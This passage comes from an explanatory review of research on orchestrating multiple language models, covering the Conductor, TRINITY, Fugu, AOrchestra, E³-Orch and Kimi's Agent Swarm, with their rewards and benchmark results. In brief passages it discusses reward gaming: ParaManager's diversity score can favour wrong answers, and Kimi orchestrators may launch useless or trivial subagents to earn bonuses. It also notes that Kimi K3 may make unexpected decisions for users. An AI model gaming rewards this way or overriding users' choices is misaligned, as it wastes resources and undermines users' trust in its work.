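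The three systems also reward wrong answers very differently. ToolOrchestra gives them nothing. In Uno-Orchestra, a correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1 depending on its cost, and a wrong one earns at most 0.1. ParaManager adds together four scores of up to 1 each, for accuracy, correct formatting, diversity and efficiency. The diversity score rewards making parallel calls and using at least three different tools. A wrong answer can earn 3 points by scoring full marks on everything except accuracy, while a correct but inefficient one that used a single tool might earn only 2. In a group containing both attempts, GRPO would favour the wrong answer. Training still improved ParaManager's accuracy, and without the diversity score, accuracy stopped improving earlier.

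### When the models change

New models come out every few months, so an orchestrator that only works with the models from its training would soon be out of date. Su and colleagues tested Orchestrator-8B with models it had not used in training, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, but kept the same search tools and code runner. It still beat the other six orchestrators on all three benchmarks and cost the least. But its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1% to 22.0%, slightly below GPT-5's score without tools.

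The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Orchestrator-8B chose badly, because the new pool had no GPT-5 and every orchestrator's score on that exam fell. Claude Opus 4.1 had no ToolOrchestra training, so a failure of that training to carry over can't explain why its score as an orchestrator fell from 34.6% to 17.8%. Orchestrator-8B's lead over the next best orchestrator grew from 2.5 points to 4.2. On FRAMES, which depends heavily on finding the right documents, the search tools had not changed and Orchestrator-8B's score fell by only 2.5 points.

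Yuan and colleagues gave ParaManager three larger models that it had not used before. Its average score on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 82.3% to 86.5%, but its lead over the best single model with voting shrank from 4.3 points to 1.6.

These results suggest that an orchestrator's score depends heavily on the models it can call, and that some of its skill in using them carries over to new ones. They don't show how much skill it loses. To measure that, researchers would have to train a second orchestrator on the new models and compare the two.

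Cui and colleagues tried to prevent their orchestrator from relying on particular models. During reinforcement learning, they showed it only labels such as "worker 1" and assigned the labels to different models for each task, so it had to judge the workers by their replies. When they showed it the real names, accuracy improved by less than one point in each subject area, but the cost rose from 16 to 82 cents per query. An orchestrator that knows the names can apparently learn to choose expensive models that improve accuracy only slightly.

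### Writing the whole sequence in advance

Deciding step by step means going back to the orchestrator after every result or batch of results, which takes time and money. Alternatively, a model can write the whole sequence before starting. In *AGENTORCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the same tasks. The team came from the University of North Carolina and Workato, a business automation software company.

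The model writes the advance plan as a program, which is in effect a fixed workflow. The program can include branches and loops, and can pass one tool's result to the next. Once written, it runs without further help from the model, and it can run again for every new customer or order.

The benchmark has 650 business procedures from Workato and 3,220 test cases, which vary the inputs and sometimes make a tool fail. The model gets a description of the procedure, with the requirements out of order, and 64 tools for services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. None of the tools is another language model, so the benchmark doesn't test the choice between models. The calls run in a simulation, so they don't send real messages or change real records. When Liu and colleagues replayed the correct calls in the simulation, the calls scored 98.5%, so errors in the simulation can't explain much of the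 results.

Half of the main score depends on following the procedure, including using the right tools in the right order, and the other half on making the right changes to the records. A model working step by step can choose its next call, but it loses points if it departs from the order in the original procedure.

| Model | Plan in advance | Step by step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% | 40.7 |
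| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 50.1% | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Thinking | 51.8% | 66.9% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 Thinking | 59.9% | 68.4% | 8.5 |

All 31 models did better choosing step by step than planning in advance, though the gap was much smaller for the strongest recent ones. Advance planning was further behind on another measure in the same study, which ignores the order of the calls and counts a case as correct only if all the changes and the final output are right. On that measure, Claude Opus 5 Thinking scored 32.3% with advance plans and 55.3% step by step, a gap of 23 points.

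Planning ahead takes far fewer calls than working step by step. Claude Opus 5 Thinking needed 650 calls to write its plans, one per procedure, and almost 12,000 to work through the cases step by step. The step-by-step calls were shorter, so the model wrote only about 1.4 times as much text in total as it did when planning ahead. That figure excludes the text it had to read at each call.

When models planned in advance, an average of 71% of cases across the models produced no run that the benchmark could score, compared with 0.5% when they worked step by step. Scores for advance plans also fell as procedures got longer, from 18.8% on those with one or two calls to 8.3% on those with six or more, while step-by-step scores stayed around 46%.

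The tools for looking up films in the first section show why this is difficult. A model working step by step can copy the film's ID from the search result into the next call, but a model planning ahead has to write an instruction that will extract the ID from a result it hasn't seen, using the correct field name. Liu and colleagues looked at 641 faulty plans that models later repaired. In 84% of them, the program was readable but had a mistake in a tool's inputs or in a reference from one step to another. Showing the model the real inputs before it wrote the plan made almost no difference on average, since those inputs don't include the tools' results.

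Checking plans before they run helps with these mistakes. When models built a plan one piece at a time, with a program accepting or rejecting each piece, scores rose by an average of 10 points across six models, although one model got worse. In another test, letting eight models see how their plans had run and revise them three times raised scores by an average of 6 points. For the three models that Liu and colleagues examined more closely, error messages available before the plan ran were enough to produce about three quarters of that gain. The weaker models therefore seem to struggle mainly with writing a valid program, and less with reacting to surprises. Invalid programs can't fully explain the results for Claude Opus 5 Thinking, which made such errors in only 6% of cases and still did worse with advance plans.

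Training also raised scores. Liu and colleagues trained five models to reproduce existing workflows for 3,000 other procedures from Workato. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to reward each model for matching the workflow's tools, inputs and structure, without running the plan. Scores rose by an average of 12 points, counting the better of the two training results for each model. GRPO improved on imitation alone for three of the five. Qwen3.8-27B reached the highest score, rising from 28.6% to 42.0%, but the same model had scored 53.3% without this training when it worked step by step.

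## Can a model be trained to plan the whole division of work?

The plans in the AGENTORCH tests were programs that called ordinary tools, and each program handled every case of a business procedure. An orchestrator can also write a new plan for every question and assign the steps to other language models. The best-documented example is the Conductor, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in December 2025. Some earlier methods instead searched for one good workflow and reused it.

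### Searching for a workflow

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had a language model write programs that define new agents. In each round of this method, often called ADAS, the model reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores, describes a new design and writes the code for it. It also checks twice that the design is new. The search program then tests the agent on sample questions, giving the model up to five chances to fix errors, and adds the agent and its score to the archive.

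Hu and colleagues had a model design agents for small visual puzzles over 25 rounds. In the third round, the model designed an agent that writes several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs tended to build on it. The best agent also used three ideas about feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored well at first. On a separate reading comprehension test, the discovered agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100.

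*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) organises the search as a tree in which every node is a complete workflow. It picks a promising workflow, or sometimes the blank template it started from, and a language model changes the prompts or code. AFlow then runs the new version on sample questions and records whether the change helped. The model can use this record when the search returns to the same workflow. Across six benchmarks, the resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones by an average of 5.7%.

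A search like this can be fairly cheap. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that an AFlow search limited to 20 rounds cost about $44. The search produced one Python script that handles every question of that type. A model designed the script, but its workflow is fixed by the time anyone uses it.

Both methods also need people to supply sample questions and a way to score the answers before the search starts. Hu and colleagues wrote a small framework for the agents and put five known designs in the archive. AFlow's developers gave it a set of ready-made steps, such as reviewing and revising an answer or combining several answers. They also fixed the language model that carries out the steps, so the search doesn't decide which model to delegate to.

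In MasRouter, which Yanwei Yue and colleagues introduced in 2025, a trained router picks a pattern of collaboration for each query, along with the roles in it and a model for each role. But people wrote the patterns, roles and prompts, so MasRouter can only combine those. Other researchers have trained models to write the whole system for each query. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) names MAS-GPT and ScoreFlow as examples. The Conductor also takes this approach.

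### How the Conductor plans

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to divide a question among seven worker models. These include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several smaller open models. The Conductor first reasons about the question in text and then writes three lists: the subtasks, the worker for each subtask, and the earlier answers each worker can see. A plan has at most five steps. A program runs them in order, and the last worker's answer goes to the user.

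One example is a programming problem about "complete" subarrays. A subarray is a run of neighbouring items in a list, and it is complete if it contains as many different values as the whole list. The list 1, 2, 1 has two different values, so it has three complete subarrays: the first two items, the last two items and the whole list. The worker has to write a program that counts them for any list. The Conductor's plan has two steps:

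| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier answers the worker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient algorithm for counting complete subarrays | None |
| 2 | Model 0 | Write the algorithm in Python | All |

The last column determines how the workers collaborate. Here the second worker has to see the algorithm to write the code. In a three-step plan, the Conductor could show the first two workers nothing, so they answer independently, and have the third compare their answers.

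The prompt identifies the workers only by number, so the Conductor has to learn from results what each is good at. In other examples from the same study, model 2 is GPT-5 and model 0 is Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the numbering is the same in this example, GPT-5 designs the algorithm and Gemini writes the code. During training, the Conductor learned that the reverse worked far better on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, with Gemini and Claude planning and GPT-5 writing the final code.

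This kind of plan covers all five of an orchestrator's decisions, but the Conductor makes them before seeing any results. Wrong references between steps are less of a problem for its plans than for the AGENTORCH programs, because the next worker is a language model that can read the previous answer in any form.

### Training the Conductor

The reward is 0 if a program can't read the three lists, 0.5 if the plan is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. Training uses GRPO. Suppose the Conductor writes four plans for the same question. Two lead to the right answer, one leads to a wrong answer, and one is unreadable. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the two good plans each get an advantage of +0.90, the wrong one gets −0.30, and the unreadable one gets −1.51.

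The half point therefore teaches the model to write readable plans early on. Once all the plans in a group are readable, the half point has no effect, because GRPO rescales the rewards so that 0.5 and 1 give the same advantages as 0 and 1. The reward also ignores cost, so nothing in it directly discourages the Conductor from using all five steps, though its plans averaged three.

The training set had 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Training ran for 200 iterations, each with four questions and 64 plans per question, for a total of 51,200 plans. At three steps per plan, that would mean about 150,000 calls to the workers. Two GPUs were enough to train the Conductor itself.

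Nielsen and colleagues also put four examples of successful plans in the prompt. Without them, the Conductor's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3% to 54.9%. Examples from other kinds of task worked better than examples from the training tasks, which gave a score of 58.3%. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the Conductor explored more when it couldn't copy a plan that fitted the question.

### Results at two budgets

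The Conductor's lead over its best worker depends on the tests and on how much the workers may write.

| Tests | Workers' budget | Conductor | Best single worker | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven benchmarks | Full | 77.3% | 74.8% (GPT-5) | 2.5 |
| Three of the seven | Full | 72.9% | 68.6% (GPT-5) | 4.3 |
| The same three | Constrained | 61.9% | 52.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9.6 |

The lead grows between the first two rows because the other four benchmarks leave less room for improvement. On MATH500, for example, GPT-5 scored 99.0% and the Conductor 99.4%. The remaining three are the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BigCodeBench (programming).

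The smaller budget explains the rest. It limits each worker to 4,096 tokens per answer and the least reasoning its settings allow. A single worker gets one answer, while the Conductor can ask for up to five. On the AIME, the Conductor solved 66.7% of the problems and the best single worker 46.7%, a difference of six problems out of 30. That difference accounts for about 70% of the lead in the last row. With a full budget, GPT-5 alone solved 90.8% of the same problems, so a team could add very little.

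So part of the large lead probably comes from extra computation. Nielsen and colleagues checked this on the other four benchmarks, where the Conductor averaged 72.4% under the constrained budget. Gemini, the best single worker, scored 64.1%. Letting it write five times as much raised its score to 67.6%, which closed about 40% of the gap.

The Conductor's plans cost an average of 2.4 cents per question on these four kinds of task. MasRouter cost 1.3 cents but scored only 56.9%. Mixture-of-Agents, in which all the workers answer and one of them combines the answers, cost 4.9 cents and scored 62.1%.

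### Where the gain comes from

Some of the gain doesn't require dividing the work. At full budgets, choosing the best single worker for each of the seven benchmarks would have averaged 75.8%, which accounts for about 40% of the Conductor's lead over GPT-5. The Conductor still beat the best worker on all seven, by 0.4 to 2.7 points.

Having different workers seems to matter more than planning alone. When Nielsen and colleagues gave every step to GPT-5, the average on the three benchmarks in the table was 69.8% at full budgets, only 1.2 points more than GPT-5 scored without a plan and 3.1 points less than the Conductor with all its workers.

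The wording of the subtasks also affects the results. Nielsen and colleagues trained a smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, that learned to choose the same workers in the same proportions as the larger one. It scored lower on LiveCodeBench, which they attribute to weaker instructions. In one example, a user asks for only the answer to a mathematics problem. The small Conductor tells the first worker to leave out the explanation, even though the second worker has to check the solution and would benefit from seeing the steps.

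This comparison suggests that a small model can learn to choose workers more easily than it can learn to write their instructions. But good instructions account for only a modest part of the gain over a single worker. In another experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Conductor chose the workers and decided what they could see, but every worker was given the same instruction, to solve the user's question. The average on the four constrained benchmarks fell from 72.4% to 70.5%, still well above Gemini's 64.1%. Three quarters of the loss came from LiveCodeBench, whose problems have many detailed requirements. Short mathematics problems probably need less explanation.

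Nielsen and colleagues also replaced the Conductor with larger models that had no training in orchestration. GPT-5 did badly when it could choose from all seven workers, partly because it used weak models to check the final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with only the three strongest workers. It averaged 71.6% on four benchmarks at full budgets, compared with 75.6% for the Conductor.

Almost all of that difference came from LiveCodeBench, where the Conductor scored 83.9% as the planner and Gemini scored 70.3%. The Conductor had trained on older problems from the same benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, which it had not trained on, it averaged 72.9% and Gemini averaged 72.0%. Training thus made a small model plan about as well as a much larger one on unfamiliar tests, and clearly better on a familiar kind of task.

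### Adapting the plan

The Conductor learned to write longer plans for harder tasks. It usually gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to one or two workers. For coding problems from LiveCodeBench, it often used three or four, with one or more planners followed by a programmer and a checker. Sometimes it handed over the planning, for example by asking Gemini to write the subtasks and direct the other models.

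A second round of training prepared the Conductor for changes in which workers were available. For each question, it could choose only from a random subset of them. Afterwards, using only the open models, which it had rarely used before, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the constrained budget. With only the three commercial models, it did as well as before. This experiment tests new combinations of familiar workers, but not the harder case of a worker that the Conductor has never used.

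Nielsen and colleagues also let the Conductor call itself as a worker. It receives the answer its first plan produced and can accept it or write another plan. This raised the average on the three constrained benchmarks from 61.9% to 63.0%, with less than twice as many calls. Most of the gain came from BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 did worse than expected. In the second round, the Conductor gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini. A Conductor that can call itself doesn't have to make every decision in advance, but it still writes one complete plan at a time.

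### TRINITY

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes another Sakana AI orchestrator, which chooses one step at a time. On each turn, a model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the conversation so far. A small added layer turns the model's internal state into ten scores, one for each of seven workers and three roles. The worker and the role with the highest scores are most likely to be chosen for the next turn.

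A thinker suggests a plan or criticises the work so far, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the solution or sends it back for revision. The process ends when a verifier accepts the solution or after five turns. TRINITY doesn't write instructions, because people have already defined each role with its own prompt. The model chooses which agent plays each role and the order of the roles.

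Training uses an evolutionary method to adjust fewer than 20,000 numbers. Each round creates about 32 slightly different versions of the orchestrator and runs each one 16 times. The method then blends the most successful versions into the starting point for the next round. It uses only whether each run succeeded, so it doesn't have to identify which decision led to the result.

On LiveCodeBench, training with evolution led to a score of 61.5%, compared with 25.3% for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. Xu and colleagues argue that each trained number has too little influence on the final result for REINFORCE to detect it. But GRPO worked well for the Conductor, so this result doesn't show that evolution is better for orchestrators in general.

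TRINITY and the Conductor can be compared quite closely, because they used the same seven workers under the same constrained budget, with at most five calls:

| Tests | TRINITY | Conductor | Conductor without written subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks similar to the training tasks | 70.4% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Three unfamiliar benchmarks | 54.2% | 61.9% | – |

On the familiar benchmarks, TRINITY did about as well as a version of the Conductor without written subtasks. The subtasks may therefore explain the difference between TRINITY and the full Conductor, though the two systems also differ in size and training. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, most of the Conductor's lead came from the 30 AIME problems. TRINITY scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench at full budgets, against the Conductor's 83.9%, so writing a complete plan isn't always an advantage.

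### Fugu

Sakana AI turned both designs into a commercial product, Fugu, which it launched in June 2026. Users send a request as if to a single model and can exclude providers from the agent pool. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. The faster one, also called Fugu, builds on TRINITY but drops the roles and picks one worker for each input. Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor and writes plans of up to five steps. Their workers include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

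Fugu first learned to predict which workers would succeed, much like the routers discussed earlier. An evolutionary algorithm then improved its choices on whole programming tasks, because some models that reason well are less reliable at editing files or using tools. Each tool result in these tasks is a new input, so Fugu can change workers partway through. In one case, GPT-5.5 began merging two versions of a program, and Fugu brought in Opus 4.8 when the versions conflicted.

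Fugu-Ultra's workers can use tools themselves. This created a problem that Sakana AI calls orchestration collapse, in which later workers follow the first worker's approach and add little. Each worker therefore sees the others' work on the current plan only if Fugu-Ultra allows it. But workers can see tool calls from earlier plans in the same conversation, so they don't need to repeat them.

A second worker with a fresh view can find mistakes that the first one missed. In one test, GPT-5.5 had to set up a server for software packages and reported that it could reach it. Fugu-Ultra then had Opus 4.8 look for risks. Opus found that GPT-5.5 had actually reached a different server left over from earlier, and GPT-5.5 used Opus's findings to complete the job.

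The technical report gives scores on 11 benchmarks, of which five appear here along with the average of all 11:

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best worker on that benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
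| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |
| Average of all 11 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

Fugu-Ultra beat all three workers on seven of the 11 benchmarks. It averaged 3.9 points more than GPT-5.5, the best single worker overall, but only 1.6 points more than a baseline that uses the best worker for each benchmark. The faster Fugu scored slightly below that baseline. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fugu scored ten points less than Opus 4.8, a model it could have called.

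These comparisons are rough, because most of the workers' scores come from the companies that made those models and may reflect different test software. Fugu-Ultra can also call several of these models for one question, so some of its lead may again come from extra computation. In another experiment, Fugu-Ultra and three single models each spent about 14 hours improving the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra had the best average result, but its lead over the next model was smaller than the variation between runs.

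Fugu-Ultra's lead has also varied between releases. *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI's April 2026 announcement of a test version, reports a score of 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 53.4% for its best worker at the time. By June, with newer workers and further training, that lead had grown from 0.8 to 4.5 points. On LiveCodeBench, Fugu-Ultra scored 93.2% both times, and its lead grew only because the workers' listed scores were lower in June. Gemini 3.1, which was listed both times, dropped from 90.3% to 88.5%, which suggests that the test or its settings changed.

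When Sakana AI launched Fugu-Ultra, it presented the system as a match for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which were not publicly available then and were not among Fugu-Ultra's workers. The GPT-6 family and Claude Opus 5 have come out since, so the June scores are a poor guide to how Fugu compares with the best single models now.

### Replanning as results arrive

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines planning with step-by-step decisions. Its orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter model, first sets a milestone, which is a checkable intermediate goal. It then plans only the subtasks for that milestone, noting which depend on others and who should do each one. Independent subtasks run at the same time. When the results come back, the orchestrator either sets another milestone or answers the question.

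Training also uses the milestones to assign credit. After a complete attempt, the training program goes back to one of the decisions, keeps everything that happened before it, and has the orchestrator choose again. It then runs the rest of the task from there. Because the alternatives share the same history, differences in their results are easier to attribute to that decision.

Later steps still involve some luck, so each decision's score accounts for how often the program has tried it. The score is the probability that the decision is more likely to succeed than a hypothetical decision that was tried the same number of times and always failed.

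| Successes | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.996 |

The score measures how strong the evidence is that a decision can work, not just how often it does. Two successes in four attempts therefore score higher than one success in one attempt, despite the lower success rate. Replacing this score with the plain success rate lowered the results by 1.7 to 3.3 points, depending on the type of task.

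E³-Orch scored highest on all seven benchmarks in the study, which cover mathematics, simulated household tasks, online shopping and research questions. It led the next best system by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Between 17% and 40% of its calls to workers ran in parallel, while the other systems compared on this measure made all their calls one after another.

One of its competitors, MAS-Orchestra, plans the whole workflow in advance. With GPT-5-mini as the worker, E³-Orch beat it by an average of 2.4 points. The advantage may come from the training method more than from replanning, as a further test with a smaller worker model suggests. Liu and colleagues trained E³-Orch with ordinary, independent attempts, and its average then fell slightly below MAS-Orchestra's in every type of task:

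| Type of task | E³-Orch | E³-Orch with ordinary training | MAS-Orchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| Household tasks and shopping | 66.5% | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| Research questions | 14.2% | 10.0% | 10.4% |

The orchestrator also learned when to use a more expensive worker. It could choose between a cheap worker and a stronger one, given anonymous descriptions of their abilities and costs. During training, the cheap worker's share of the calls rose from 59% to 75% on MATH500 but fell from 55% to 32% on the household tasks. When Liu and colleagues added a third worker after training, E³-Orch's average improved. MasRouter lost at least 7.8 points when they extended its pool of workers or the workers' descriptions.

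## Can agents create their own helpers during a task?

Most of the orchestrators described so far choose from a list of workers that people drew up beforehand, though some, like the Conductor, can also call themselves. Other systems let the orchestrator define a new worker during a task and start it immediately. The new worker, called a subagent, runs on an existing language model, often the same one as the orchestrator, but has its own instructions and working memory. One model can therefore run as a hundred subagents at the same time, and the orchestrator has to decide how many it needs as well as what each one does.

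### What a subagent receives

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe every agent by four items: an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. For the Roman numeral program in the first section, an orchestrator could define a tester like this:

| Item | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The subtask and what counts as success | Write 20 tests, some with invalid numerals |
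| Context | The information the subagent can see | The user's request, but not the program |
| Tools | The actions it can take | Running code, but not editing files |
| Model | The language model that does the work | The cheap model |

Leaving the program out of the tester's context keeps the tester from repeating the program's mistakes. The tester still needs the user's request to know whether to accept IIII.

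AOrchestra's orchestrator has only two actions. "Delegate" starts a subagent from the four items, and "Finish" ends the run with an answer. It can't search the web or run a command itself. The subagent works alone and sends back a short summary, any files it made and any error messages. The orchestrator then chooses its next action.

Earlier designs left some of the four items fixed. In some, a subagent was a copy of the main agent with an empty memory. This kept long tasks from cluttering the main agent's context, but the copy had no special abilities. In others, people wrote a set of specialist roles in advance, so no agent was well suited to a subtask outside those roles.

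Ruan and colleagues first tested AOrchestra without training it. The table shows its results with Gemini 3 Flash next to the best score that any other agent program tested reached with the same model. When three tries are allowed, a task counts as solved if at least one try succeeds.

| Benchmark | AOrchestra, one try | Best other agent, one try | AOrchestra, three tries | Best other agent, three tries |
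|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 80.0% | 66.1% | 86.1% | 72.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 52.9% | 34.3% | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 82.0% | 64.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% |

On the software problems, AOrchestra's lead shrinks from 18 points to one when every agent gets three tries. Its advantage there was mostly that it solved problems more reliably, since the other agents could solve most of them too. On GAIA, the extra tries hardly change its lead. The results also depend on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a simple coding agent called Mini-SWE beat AOrchestra on the software problems by 84% to 76%.

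One of the comparisons looks unreliable. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code solved only 25% of the software problems, while a basic agent loop solved 63%. The way the test ran Claude Code may have put it at a disadvantage.

Training the orchestrator to imitate expert examples raised its GAIA score by 11.5 points. In a separate experiment, another model read records of past runs, with their results and costs, and rewrote the orchestrator's prompt. That added 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

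### Training Kimi K2.5 to run a swarm

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to start subagents. It released the model in January 2026 and calls the feature Agent Swarm. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a guide for users, traces the idea to June 2025, when an employee was trying to get Kimi to collect stock market information every day. She had written about a hundred lines of rules for when each step should happen when she realised she was writing a multi-agent system by hand.

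According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents run on earlier, frozen versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers much like search results. If the subagents were learning too, the training program couldn't easily separate the effects of better delegation from those of better subagents. Moonshot started with small subagents to save computing power and later moved to larger ones.

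The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = task success + (first weight × bonus for starting subagents in parallel) + (second weight × share of subagents that finish their subtasks)

The first bonus counters what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator defaults to doing everything itself. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen choices that the model tries. An orchestrator that is still bad at delegating will often do better alone, so without the bonus it might stop using subagents before it learns to use them well.

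But an orchestrator can earn that bonus by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, which the report calls spurious parallelism. The second bonus discourages this by rewarding only subtasks that subagents complete. An orchestrator could game that bonus too, by handing out trivial subtasks that are easy to complete but do nothing for the user.

Suppose each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, and both weights start at 0.3.

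| Attempt | Success | Parallel bonus | Finish bonus | Reward early in training | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Useful subagents, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Subagents that never finish, wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Subagents with trivial subtasks, wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

With weights of 0.6, the last attempt would receive a reward of 1.2 early in training, more than a right answer found alone. ParaManager's reward has a similar weakness. Moonshot addresses this by reducing both weights to zero during training, so that only the result counts by the end.

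That leaves the first two attempts with the same reward, so the reward would no longer favor using subagents if the orchestrator could do equally well alone. Moonshot therefore chose tasks that are hard for a single agent to complete within its limits. Some require searching many independent sources, and others involve reading long documents or downloading many files. The prompts don't include instructions to work in parallel. Both accuracy and the number of subagents working at once rose during training.

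### Critical steps

The limit on each attempt counts critical steps, which measure roughly how long a task takes when some of the work happens side by side. The report divides a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents, and the stage lasts as long as the slowest of them:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

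Say a user wants a comparison of three companies. The orchestrator starts one subagent per company, then starts two more to check doubtful findings, then writes the answer.

| Stage | Orchestrator's steps | Subagents' steps | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | 8, 5 and 12 | 13 | 26 |
| Checking | 1 | 3 and 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Answer | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 32 | 19 | 35 |

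A single agent would need about 33 steps for the same work, so with a limit of 20 it would run out of steps before answering, while the team would finish.

The measure rewards splitting a job only if the split shortens the stage. If the orchestrator splits the 12-step job into two six-step jobs, the slowest subagent in the first stage takes eight steps and the critical-step total falls to 15. Splitting the five-step job changes nothing, because the other subagents are still working. Adding ten useless two-step subagents doesn't change the critical-step total either, although the system now takes 55 steps in all. Critical steps therefore give an orchestrator no reason to start useless subagents, but they don't penalise it for the extra computing.

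### Larger swarms and later models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement gives the swarm's maximum size as 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, an average of 15 steps each if all 100 are working. *Kimi K2.6*, from April 2026, raises the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, or about 13 each. These are the company's own figures for what the system can handle, not for a typical run.

Two benchmarks show most clearly what the swarm adds. BrowseComp tests whether a system can find obscure facts on the web. WideSearch requires collecting many facts at once, and both missing and wrong entries lower the score.

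| System | BrowseComp | WideSearch |
|---|---|---|
| K2.5 alone | 60.6% | 72.7% |
| K2.5 alone, clearing its memory when full | 74.9% | – |
| K2.5 swarm | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| K2.6 alone, managing its memory | 83.2% | 80.8% |
| K2.6 swarm | 86.3% | – |

The K2.5 swarm beat the plain single agent by almost 18 points on BrowseComp, but by only 3.5 points once the single agent could clear its memory and keep going. So a single agent could get about 80% of the gain without any subagents. The K2.6 swarm led by 3.1 points over a single agent that also managed its memory. A swarm helps with memory because each subagent keeps its own notes and passes only the important findings to the orchestrator.

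The time saving was larger. On WideSearch, the K2.5 swarm reached the same score as a single agent 3 to 4.5 times faster, and the advantage grew as the target score rose. On Moonshot's own swarm benchmark, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, but the company designed those tasks to suit parallel work. A swarm task also uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task, according to the user guide.

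K2.6 working alone scored higher on both benchmarks than the K2.5 swarm had three months earlier. The same happened in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a much larger model that can process about a million tokens at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 90.4% on BrowseComp without any memory management, above the K2.6 swarm's 86.3%, and lists no separate swarm score.

K3 can still use subagents. In one of Moonshot's examples, more than 20 of them worked at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. The announcement gives no maximum size for a swarm. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report, attributes the model's reliability on long tasks to reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an unclear request, because its training emphasised long and difficult tasks.

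K2.6 also came with a preview of Claw Groups, in which the orchestrator works with agents it didn't create. Users can add agents that run on any device and any model, with their own tools and memories, and people can take part. The orchestrator matches tasks to their skills and, if an agent fails or stalls, gives the task to another or divides the work differently.

### Credit for starting a subagent

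Moonshot's user guide claims that freezing the subagents means all the credit and blame belong to the orchestrator. Freezing them does settle which model to adjust, but it doesn't show which of the orchestrator's decisions were good. For example, the orchestrator might have started 40 subagents when five of them found everything that mattered. The technical report points out that whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each subagent worked.

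Like basic GRPO, the training algorithm gives every part of an attempt the same score, so a successful attempt reinforces the decision to start the 35 useless subagents along with the decision to start the five useful ones.

It is also hard to tell whether a single subagent helped, because no one can see how the same run would have gone without it. Zhang treats this as a basic limit on what training can learn from records of completed runs. Comparing different attempts at the same task helps a little, but an attempt without the subagent probably differs in other ways too.

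A researcher could go back to the moment before the orchestrator started the subagent and run the rest of the task many times, with and without it. Suppose the true success rate is 80% with the subagent and 70% without. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 300 runs of each kind, and that would evaluate only one decision about one subagent. E³-Orch, which reruns tasks from a shared starting point, makes similar comparisons with far fewer runs, so its results are less certain.

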